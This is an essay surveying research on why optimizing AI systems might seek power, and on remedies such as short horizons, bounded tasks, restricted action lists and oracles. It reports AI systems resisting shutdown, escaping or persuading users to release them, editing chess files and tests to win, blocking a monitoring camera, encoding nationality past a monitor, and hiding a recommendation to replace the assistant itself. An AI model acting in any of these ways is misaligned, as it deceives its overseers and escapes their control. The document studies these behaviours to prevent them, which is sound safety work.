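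Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained the resistance to being turned off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot built to play chess well can't play once it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, explains why the robot would acquire resources. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors.

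Suppose the robot plays one game a day, wins 60% of its games, and is scored on the total number of games it wins. Its owner plans to switch it off after 100 days, so it can expect 60 wins. If it disables the switch and its hardware lasts 1,000 days, it can expect 600. If it also spends 100 of those days earning money for better hardware instead of playing, and then wins 90% of its games, it can expect 810. Disabling the switch and earning money both raise its expected score, even though the score counts only wins.

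For the robot to choose the third plan, its actions must be able to affect the switch and the bank account. It must also represent them, at least well enough to predict that a robot without power wins no games. Without such a prediction, training by trial and error could still reinforce an action that happens to disable the switch, but it is unlikely to find a long financial plan. The plan must also raise the score on balance. If the score covered only today's game, a plan to stay on for 1,000 days would add nothing to it.

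An ordinary chess engine doesn't meet these conditions, and this is the main objection to Omohundro in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018). The paper argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which its designers defined it, so more computing power can't make a chess program look for ways to win outside that space. This is right about any program that searches only among legal moves, since such a search can't return a plan to buy a computer however long it runs. But the options of Omohundro's robot include physical movements and messages to other machines, and these can bring about a win. A language model that plays chess through a command line, as in some recent experiments, is more like the robot than the engine.

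### A target of one million paperclips

The robot's goal of winning as many games as possible is never complete. Giving a system a goal it can complete might not solve this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a system that has to make a million paperclips instead of as many as it can. He argues that it would never be completely certain it had succeeded, because its count or its sensors could be wrong. If nothing else affects its score, the system has a reason to keep checking and to acquire whatever makes the checks more reliable.

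Suppose a system scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and there is a 1% chance that its first count was wrong. Each recount finds and repairs 90% of any remaining errors. The expected score is 0.99 after the first count, 0.999 after one recount, 0.9999 after two and 0.99999 after three. Every recount adds something, so the system never has a reason to stop. If each recount also lowered the score by 0.0005, the system would stop after two, because the third would add only 0.00009.

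A drastic plan isn't automatically better. Seizing a warehouse full of precision scales might provoke the owners to interfere, and if that created even a 0.1% chance of losing the paperclips, a system that had already recounted twice would do better to leave the warehouse alone. A finite target, like the widget factory's target of 15, leaves some incentive to do more, but how far the system goes depends on what it can do safely and without lowering its score.

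Another remedy is to tell the system to stop once the chance of success reaches 99%. A drastic plan and a modest one that both reach this threshold then satisfy the objective equally well, so something other than the objective determines which one the optimizer finds first.

### How the options in an environment shape the best strategy

Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument using finite Markov decision processes, which are decision problems with a limited number of states and actions where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment.

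Suppose a robot stands at a junction. An off switch is to the left, and once the robot is off, it stays off. A corridor to the right leads to three rooms, and the robot must enter one and stay there. Its objective is to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only its final location matters. If each of the four final locations has a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being off has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the robot should go right.

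The same fraction holds for the narrowest objectives possible here, which reward one final location and ignore the rest. Going right is optimal for three of these four objectives. It would be optimal for one of two if the corridor led to a single room, and for 99 of 100 if it led to 99 rooms. The fraction depends on the number of options in the environment, not on the number of features in the objective.

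The general proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose the outcomes on the right include a copy of those on the left, plus some more. For every reward function that makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes right strictly better. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, right is strictly better at least as often as left.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

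POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula averages over many reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, because the robot gets that state's reward, whatever it is. The corridor has a power of ¾, which is the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

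The horizon also affects the robot's choice. With γ at zero, only the reward in the next state matters, so the rooms beyond the corridor make no difference. If all states' rewards come from the same distribution, the off state and the corridor are then equally likely to have the higher reward.

The theorem supports a conditional version of Omohundro's claim. For most objectives, an agent that maximizes average reward will avoid shutdown if its environment allows it to and shutdown closes off other outcomes. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score. But the agent can gain power only within the maze, because no strategy in that model reaches beyond it.

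The theorem also covers only optimal strategies in environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. It gives equal weight to all rearrangements of a reward function, although designers don't choose among them at random. In some environments, seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking strategies tend to take power from others, which is the main worry about the chess robot.

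Philosophers have since examined the same question with decision theory. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias toward leaving less to chance, preserving their present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no such bias toward the other subgoals Bostrom lists as generally useful, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find are weak grounds for expecting catastrophe. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the claim may be of little use for prediction. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute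 power.

These replies weaken predictions about an agent whose goal is unknown. They matter less for the chess robot, because its goal is known, so anyone can work out whether a plan would bring it more wins. In the numerical example above, disabling the switch raises the expected number of wins from 60 to 600, whether or not most other goals would favor it. If the robot were instead scored on being switched off by noon, the same calculation would favor leaving the switch alone.

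### Bounded tasks with costs

Drexler accepts Minsky's observation but denies that it applies to AI systems in general. Bostrom's list of useful subgoals, which also includes self-preservation and greater intelligence, is relevant to agents whose goals concern the future. Drexler takes these to be goals of indefinite scope and duration. His example of the opposite is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Owning a data center next year would not improve that translation, and planning to own one would waste resources.

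Drexler also uses one of Bostrom's own premises, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, Drexler points out, people can apply very high intelligence to tasks with narrow limits in time and scope, and making the system more intelligent does not by itself widen the task.

Drexler also argues that because a task is bounded, its objective gives no credit for remote or long-term effects. If the objective also penalizes resource use and effects outside the task, remote plans lower the system's score with no offsetting gain, and stronger optimization makes the system better at rejecting them. This reverses the usual worry about powerful optimizers, because a weak search might settle for a wasteful plan that a thorough one would discard.

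For example, a translation program might produce a document of quality 95 out of 100 using one computer, or of quality 97 by taking control of 1,000 computers. If only quality counts, the second plan scores higher. If 0.1 points are deducted for each computer used, the first plan scores 94.9 and the second scores −3. The program could still carry out the second plan, and a better optimizer might be more likely to find it, but it would also estimate the plan's low score more accurately.

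Drexler suggests that developers penalize a system for using computation while they optimize it, and the penalty need not match the actual price of computing. This discourages modeling and planning outside the system's task, which leaves less scope for a perverse plan, even of a kind that nobody anticipated. He expects the same pressure to remove capabilities that the task does not use.

Drexler thinks these conditions are natural for commercial services. A customer wants a translation or an engineering design within a certain time and at a reasonable price. Larger projects break down into tasks such as consulting users, choosing components, monitoring quality and upgrading software, each with its own limits. He grants that an economy of such services would still accumulate resources and improve its technology, as economies do today, but as the combined effect of many separate tasks, without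 any single system planning it.

The penalties for using resources and causing side effects limit the program's choice of means more than the deadline does. In the translation example, a one-hour deadline would remove any reason to own computers next year, but it would not stop the program from taking control of 1,000 computers for the hour. A deadline makes late results worthless, but it still allows any means that produces results in time, however wide-ranging, and the penalties are what make those means unattractive.

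Those penalties also depend on what is measured. A program that loses points only for using its own computers can avoid the penalty by using somebody else's, unless the penalty for off-task effects covers that too. The designer again has to specify which effects matter, which is the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell met when they tried to hold omitted attributes fixed. Drexler proposes training a model on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would approve of. The model could flag many harmful effects that no designer had listed, although its predictions would themselves be a proxy for what people want.

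A simple goal doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Drexler himself gives the clearest illustration, which he calls "unpleasantly realistic". A learning system can read and write to the internet, and its objective is to maximize the net flow of money into certain accounts. This objective involves only one number, but to raise the value of a short position (a bet that a price will fall), the system could manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

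So Drexler and Omohundro disagree less about the logic than they seem to. Omohundro's warning applies to a robot built without special precautions, and time limits, resource charges and penalties for side effects are all precautions. Drexler believes that ordinary engineering and competition will lead developers to include most of them, because waste is expensive. He is predicting what developers will build, and his prediction seems safer for a translation service than for a system that a firm tells to make as much money as it can.

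### Simple, satisfiable and short

Participants in the dispute conflate three properties of a goal. A goal is narrow if it specifies few features of the outcome. It is satisfiable if some achievable outcome gets the highest possible score. It has a short horizon if only results within a short time count. The table shows how a goal can have some of these properties without the others.

| Goal | Features mentioned | Satisfiable? | Horizon |
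|---|---|---|---|
| Win as many chess games as possible | One | No | Unlimited |
| Win the present game | One | Yes | End of the game |
| Have a million paperclips | One | Yes | Unlimited |
| Bring in as much money as possible by 5 p.m. | One | No | Hours |
| Keep a city's traffic, noise and air quality within legal limits for an hour | Several | Yes | One hour |
| Make a country as healthy, rich and well educated as possible | Several | No | Unlimited |

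Minsky's argument is strongest for the first goal in the table, which has no deadline and for which more resources always help. Bostrom's paperclip argument shows that a system with a satisfiable goal can still have a reason to continue, because it can nearly always make success slightly more likely. The goal of making money by 5 p.m. has a deadline, but a system with internet access could do a lot of damage before then. The city goal is the broadest short-horizon goal, and its legal limits on noise and pollution rule out some harmful means that a narrower goal would allow.

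A short horizon has an advantage over the other two properties because it removes the value of plans whose benefits come late, even if the designer doesn't know what those plans are. That makes it an attractive safeguard against strategies nobody has thought of, and researchers can test it by changing only the horizon.

### Experiments on shortening the horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take a first step that earns nothing by itself but makes a high reward possible at the second. The researchers were concerned with what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which the undesired result requires at least two steps.

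Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts each action only according to the reward for that action. Because a system trained this way could be too short-sighted to do anything complicated, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action looks for the future. At each step, the system therefore maximizes

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterward. The system can still learn the first half of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance why that half would be useful.

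In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The main reward for the program was the fraction of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran the training ten times with each method.

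After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing ten copies of one trivial test. For a problem that asked for a list in sorted order, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model got a lower reward during training but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

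The second experiment used artificial loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

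With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, in more negative terms than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

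These comparisons isolate the effect of the horizon unusually well because, in each experiment, both models had the same objective for each step, the same possible outputs and the same starting knowledge. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first. Farquhar and colleagues report that both models tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

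A third experiment varied the length of the horizon. In a small grid world, an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box in the hole. An agent can score higher by using one box to block the camera's view and then pushing both into the hole. Agents that optimized a single step with good approval pushed in one box, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking required more boxes, it appeared only at longer horizons.

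*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 follow-up, recomputed the comparison from the original researchers' released data. The reward-hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA and perfect approval. In small pilot runs, the follow-up replaced the perfect approval with approval that a model had learned. The best calibrated version also showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The follow-up attributes this result to too little optimization.

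A system that optimizes one step at a time will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one that optimizes the whole sequence, and some of what it misses may be valuable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a mistake and later thought it brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems (as of early 2025), for which better monitoring is probably enough.

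The result also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result in place of the overseer's judgment. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that steered the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Its horizon was still a single step, but the approval now depended on the outcome. Something similar could happen if the overseer consulted a prediction market, since traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

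Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that their method is guaranteed to work. A short-sighted system may still take the first step of a hack because that step is itself rewarded, and they construct a small decision problem in which looking two steps ahead gives a total reward of −91 and looking one step ahead gives 91. The method also doesn't help when a hack takes only one action. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer, which requires no planning across steps.

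These experiments also provide little direct evidence about Minsky's machine. The models had no way to reach a power supply or a bank account, so their hacks stayed inside the task. The results support the smaller claim that a narrow goal with a long horizon can reward tampering with the evaluation, and that shortening the horizon removes this particular incentive.

The horizon in these experiments is a number of steps, and a step can be a single word or a whole program. A system that can launch any program in one action could do a great deal within a horizon of one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps well below the size at which one could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They write that this may be a strong constraint for systems far more capable than people, and that nobody yet knows how small the steps would have to be.

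## How much does a short list of permitted actions rule out?

Removing an action from a system's list rules out every strategy that uses it, whatever the objective. But a short list can still leave a huge number of strategies, and what they can do depends on how the task environment responds to each action.

### Counting the remaining strategies

Suppose a robot on a large open grid can move up, down, left or right, and makes 20 moves. It has four choices each time, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. In general, k actions over n steps give kⁿ sequences. If the robot can no longer move left, 3²⁰ sequences remain, or about 3.5 billion. Removing one of the four actions therefore eliminates more than 99% of the sequences.

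That percentage is a poor measure of safety, because many sequences end on the same square. The 1.1 trillion sequences end on only 441 different squares. Without leftward moves, the robot can still end on 231 of them, and the other 210 are all to the left of its starting point. Removing leftward moves therefore protects a vase on the left, even from a robot whose objective is to break vases, but does nothing to protect a vase on the right.

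Extra steps can also make up for missing actions. A system with only two actions can produce as many different sequences in 40 steps as the robot with four actions can in 20. A person whose keyboard has only the keys 0 and 1 can write any computer program by pressing them often enough, because computers store programs as strings of those two digits. The program has an effect only if a machine runs it.

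A system has more possible strategies than sequences of actions, because a strategy can respond to what the system observes. If the robot makes two moves and sees either a red or a green light in between, it has 16 sequences but 64 strategies. Each strategy combines one of four first moves with one of four second moves for each color. Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite set of strategies always has some unhackable proxy, but such a set can still be far too large for anyone to check.

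### When the only action is writing

A language model produces text one piece at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so its list of actions is simple in the same way as the two-key keyboard's. Its effects depend on who or what reads the text. If the text goes to a command line, the model can do anything the command line can. If it goes to a nurse, the model can influence a patient's dose, and if it goes to an investor, the price of a share. Connecting the same model to a different reader therefore changes the strategies available to it without changing its list of outputs.

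In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. They point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the people who read its answers. A sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled oracle might persuade its users to give it more control, or might give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release. They see a very weak version of this in news aggregators that keep showing people stories that reinforce their views.

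An oracle can influence events even if it isn't trying to escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one whose goal is to give the answer most likely to come true. If it has a lot of freedom in phrasing the answer, it may choose wording that makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Someone who asks about future dangers usually wants a warning that leads people to prevent them.

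### Chess with and without access to the files

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, can make only legal moves in the game it plays, but this restriction left room for superhuman play. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the size of its chess move encoding as 8 × 8 × 73, or 4,672 entries, only a small fraction of them legal in any one position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it through self-play, starting from random moves and with no chess knowledge except the rules. During training, it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. In 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

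In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, gave language models the same goal but widened their set of actions by giving them access to the game's files. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the study, in which the models faced Stockfish from a losing position. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, changed those files in a substantial fraction of trials without any suggestion that they should. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

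AlphaZero could only make legal moves, and no sequence of legal moves edits a file, so nobody had to run a game to know that it would never depart from ordinary play. When models had file access, researchers had to measure how often they departed from it, and the rate varied with the model and the hint.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action space, because the systems also differed in knowledge, training and position. The language models knew about files and computers, unlike AlphaZero. They were also losing, so they had more to gain from another route to victory than AlphaZero, which was stronger than its opponent. A cleaner test would give one language model the same position with and without access to the files.

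Lucca (2026) ran a related comparison in *Legal Is Not Good*, holding knowledge and training constant. Lucca wrote a small two-player strategy game, hexfolk, so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, played it under two conditions. In one, they wrote each move as free text, and a referee ended their turn if the move was invalid. In the other, they picked a number from a list of legal moves.

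About 98% of the models' decisions were invalid with free text, and none were with the list. Both models also played better with the list, winning 41 and 38 of 50 games against their free-text versions. But even with the list, Llama won only 5 of its 50 games against a program that picked legal moves at random, and Ministral won only 1. Lucca had predicted before the games that both would beat that program. They seem to have lost partly because they ended their turns early, with units idle and money unspent.

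A search program choosing from the same legal moves beat the random player in all 200 of their games and won at least 89% of its games against each of the other hand-written programs. The list of actions ensured that players followed the rules, but their skill still ranged from worse than chance to better than every other program. Lucca tested no frontier model, so the poor results do not show how well the strongest language models would play hexfolk.

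### Harm from ordinary actions

Shortening the list of permitted actions does not help if harmful strategies use the same actions as useful ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a simulated highway, where a neural network controlled the acceleration of some of the cars. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge from a ramp, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway could go faster. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Every car needs to be able to stop, so the designers could not have prevented this by removing that action.

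Pan and colleagues also varied the action space directly, in an early experiment on small networks. They kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen amount. For example, an acceleration of 0.4 becomes 0 if that amount is 1, but stays 0.4 if it is 0.1. As the choices became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. This was one of several checks on their main result, which was about network size, and they ran it only in the traffic simulator. It suggests that finer control can give an optimizer more ways to sacrifice what the proxy leaves out, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is elsewhere.

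The number of actions available in these environments predicted little about whether a flawed proxy would lower the true reward. In an epidemic simulation, a policymaker could only tighten social distancing rules, relax them or leave them alone each day, but over 200 days those three options allow more than 10⁹⁵ sequences. When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the political cost reduced the true reward. The system had eighteen actions in the video game Riverraid, yet using larger networks did not reduce the true reward under either of two flawed proxies. Longer training on one of those proxies did reduce it.

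Language models can also exploit a flawed score when they have only a few possible answers. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models from several companies in eight settings. In one, the model answered a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Choosing that answer takes a single letter, and the short list of permitted answers did not prevent this because the wrong answer was on it. The setting was among the three with the highest average rates of specification gaming.

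Another of their settings gave an email assistant two options for each message, telling the user to read it or to ignore it. One message recommended replacing the assistant with a better one. In a comparison condition, the message recommended replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. Answering "ignore" more often when the assistant's own replacement was at stake counted as gaming, because it hid the recommendation from the user. Even a one-word answer can affect the decisions of someone who relies on the system to choose what to read.

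A short list of tools has the same weakness when training rewards an agent for using them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines AI research agents whose tools only look things up, in sources such as the web or a private document collection. Training usually rewards these agents for correctly formatted tool calls and for a correct final answer. Agents trained this way can come to rely on one tool, or make searches that don't influence their reasoning. Such an agent appears to have researched its answer, but it would have written the same thing if the searches had returned something different.

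### Access to the tests, or better instructions?

If a model misuses an action, its developer can remove the action or tell the model not to use it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared these remedies on programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the written description, for instance by requiring the same input to produce both 4 and 5. They told models to follow the description, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. The tasks included short algorithm problems and repairs to large pieces of real software.

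On the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave models three levels of access to the tests. With full access, a model could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, it could read them, but editing them had no effect on the score. With hidden tests, it could do neither. In separate experiments, they changed the wording of the instructions, or let a model stop and call for a person when it found an error in the task.

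*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead added actions to existing text games such as Wordle. Besides making the usual game moves, a model could use tools for exploring files, which the original games did not allow. The objective was still to win the game. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the solution in some games, and recorded automatically whether a model used them. Across twelve models and four kinds of cheating, models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

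| Change | What it alters | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Removes reading and editing | Falls to nearly zero | Lower scores on ordinary repair tasks |
| Read-only tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Removes editing | Stops test editing but leaves other methods | Scores recover |
| Stricter instructions, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | Only the request | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% | No significant change |
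| Stricter instructions, software repairs (Zhong and colleagues) | Only the request | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54% | Not reported |
| Option to stop and call a person (Zhong and colleagues) | Adds an action | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9% | Fairly small loss |
| Explicit ban on hacking in games (Roth and colleagues) | Only the request | Falls, but not to zero | Not reported |

Giving models read-only access to the tests shows what removing one permitted action achieves. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, several of which involved only the program they were supposed to write. Removing the ability to write programs would have stopped those methods too, but made the task impossible.

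Hiding the tests was more effective because it also removed information. A model that can't see a faulty test can't write a program to fit it, except by luck or by making the program accept nearly anything. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from such permissive programs. Hiding the tests also hurt honest performance, because programmers learn from tests what the software should do.

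The faults planted by Roth and colleagues show a similar difference between what a model can do and what it knows. Models exploited faults in the games' code in 34.8% of runs on average, the highest rate of the four kinds of cheating. A model can often exploit such a fault with an ordinary game move that the program wrongly accepts. The file tools let the model read the code and discover the fault, so removing the tools would make the fault harder to find but leave it in the game.

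Instructions had much less consistent effects than hidden tests did. The strictest wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them. In the games, Roth and colleagues tested five models with different instructions. All five cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told not to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told each model exactly which exploit to avoid. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Rates fell almost to zero in a sales task but much less in programming.

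Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such bans to be less effective in real use, because developers rarely know every exploit in advance. A list of permitted actions, unlike a list of prohibitions, excludes actions the designer never thought of. But it doesn't prevent unforeseen combinations of permitted actions. General instructions such as "play fair" do apply to those combinations, although a model may not follow them.

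Permitting more actions can make a system safer. Adding the option to call for a person reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 far more than stricter instructions had on the same kind of task. It didn't remove any way to cheat, but it gave the models an honest alternative to submitting another program. It reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback, by contrast, increased cheating on impossible repair tasks from 33% to 38%, while raising the average success rate on ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

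These figures are better evidence that access creates opportunities to cheat than of how often models would deliberately cheat at work. Zhong and colleagues could identify cheating with certainty only by making the tasks impossible, and models may behave differently when an honest solution exists. Roth and colleagues counted it as a hack whenever a model read a solution file, although they acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity. In their main comparison of the twelve models, they also did not state whether the models could look at other files.

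### Systems limited to a fixed set of answers

The most restricted useful system may be one that can only choose an answer from a list. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. In its extreme form, it answers a single question with yes or no. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward for escaping. In their model, it chooses among outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e, where e leads to its release. An oracle that maximizes its reward will choose e if it can, so the reward for escaping affects its choice only if e is on the list.

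A short list of permitted answers protects people only if none of the answers is dangerous, and somebody has to know that or at least have strong grounds to believe it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. If that estimate is too high, a sufficiently capable oracle would find a dangerous message short enough to be permitted.

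A series of safe answers can also add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 32 different answers. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is safe by itself, but the designers have not checked the 1,024 combinations. If both oracles receive their rewards only at the end, each could supply half of a harmful message. A series of 20 yes-or-no answers is enough to distinguish more than a million messages.

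Armstrong and O'Rourke require that an oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, and that the designers verify and reward each part of a longer answer before asking for another. This is possible for some questions, such as where something is located, which the oracle can answer by narrowing the search one region at a time. The requirement rules out questions where nobody can judge the first half of the answer without the second.

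An oracle limited to two harmless-looking answers can still influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's forecasts. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made 6 million without a forecast, and the oracle can answer only 6 million or 10 million. If it answers 6 million, the profit is 7.8 million and the forecast is off by 1.8 million. If it answers 10 million, the profit is 10.2 million and the forecast is off by 0.2 million. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore answer 10 million, changing the profit it was supposed to predict.

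Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by changing the reward instead of the list. On occasions chosen at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so its best answer is its forecast for a world in which nobody reads it, which here is 6 million. Its answers can be any length, but people can ask it only questions that the automatic system can score. Its forecasts are also wrong about the actual world whenever publishing them changes the outcome.

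The main drawback of a low-bandwidth oracle is that it cannot suggest anything its designers left off the list. A translation system limited to 1,000 approved sentences could do no more than a phrasebook. An oracle that answers only yes or no can judge a bridge design that an engineer submits, but it can't explain what is wrong with it or draw a better one. A longer list makes the system more useful but takes longer to check for dangerous answers.

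Scoring the answers can also be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking an oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. Funding only the oracle's choice would leave nothing to compare it with, so they suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results. The funder then pays for two projects to get one recommendation, and somebody must already have proposed both.

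## When is a task environment closed, and when does it only look closed?

A task environment is closed if it is limited to a stated set of things. Designers usually judge this from the task's rules, but an optimizer interacts with the machine or computer program that carries out those rules. If that machine or program allows things that aren't in the rules, the environment is open even though it looks closed on paper.

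An environment can be open in either of two directions. Something outside the stated set may affect the score and make the result misleading, as when the temperature of a laboratory changes how well a circuit works. Or the system may affect something outside the set and harm people who have nothing to do with the task, as when a program deletes a stranger's files.

### Chess as a logical game and chess in the world

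*Logical game*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two versions of chess. In logical chess, the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its unalterable laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent is looking away. The language models that edited the game's computer files in Palisade's study were playing real-world chess, since those files don't exist in logical chess.

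Yudkowsky says real-world chess is a rich domain and logical chess is not. A domain is rich relative to human intelligence if it is too large and irregular for people to search all its best strategies, and if its known rules don't let people easily set absolute limits on what can happen in it.

| Domain | Can people search all the best strategies? | Do the known rules set absolute limits? | Rich? |
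|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logical chess | No | Yes | No |
| Either game against a person in the world | No | No | Yes |

Logical chess shows why the definition needs both conditions. Nobody can search all of its strategies, but we can prove that White will never have more than 16 pieces, however strong the players are, because captures remove pieces and promotion replaces a pawn with one other piece.

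Tic-tac-toe is much smaller. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill its nine squares, so a computer can check them all. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the website LessWrong, concludes that people can contain any agent playing formal tic-tac-toe, meaning they can anticipate everything it might do, as long as there is no real-world opponent to manipulate. Against a human opponent, the agent has other ways to win.

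The definition also depends on what people know. *Strong uncontainability* argues that, for most real-world problems, people in the 10th century could not have verified the best solutions available to modern science. They could have listed every rule of nature known at the time and still missed the ones those solutions rely on.

By this standard, nearly everything physical is rich, even a chess engine on a laptop, because nobody can set absolute limits on what a physical machine might do. But the engine still searches only legal moves. The term "rich" is therefore more useful for identifying unproven assumptions about safety than for estimating how likely a system is to violate them.

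### A powerful search in a small domain

Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, is a very effective optimizer that nobody considers dangerous. To find the square root of 2, it starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

½(x + 2/x).

Starting from 1, Newton's method for the square root of 2 gives guesses of 1.5, about 1.4167 and about 1.414216, the last of which is within three millionths of the answer. Running the method for longer only produces more correct digits. It is harmless because its domain contains only numbers, and the best possible result is a very accurate answer.

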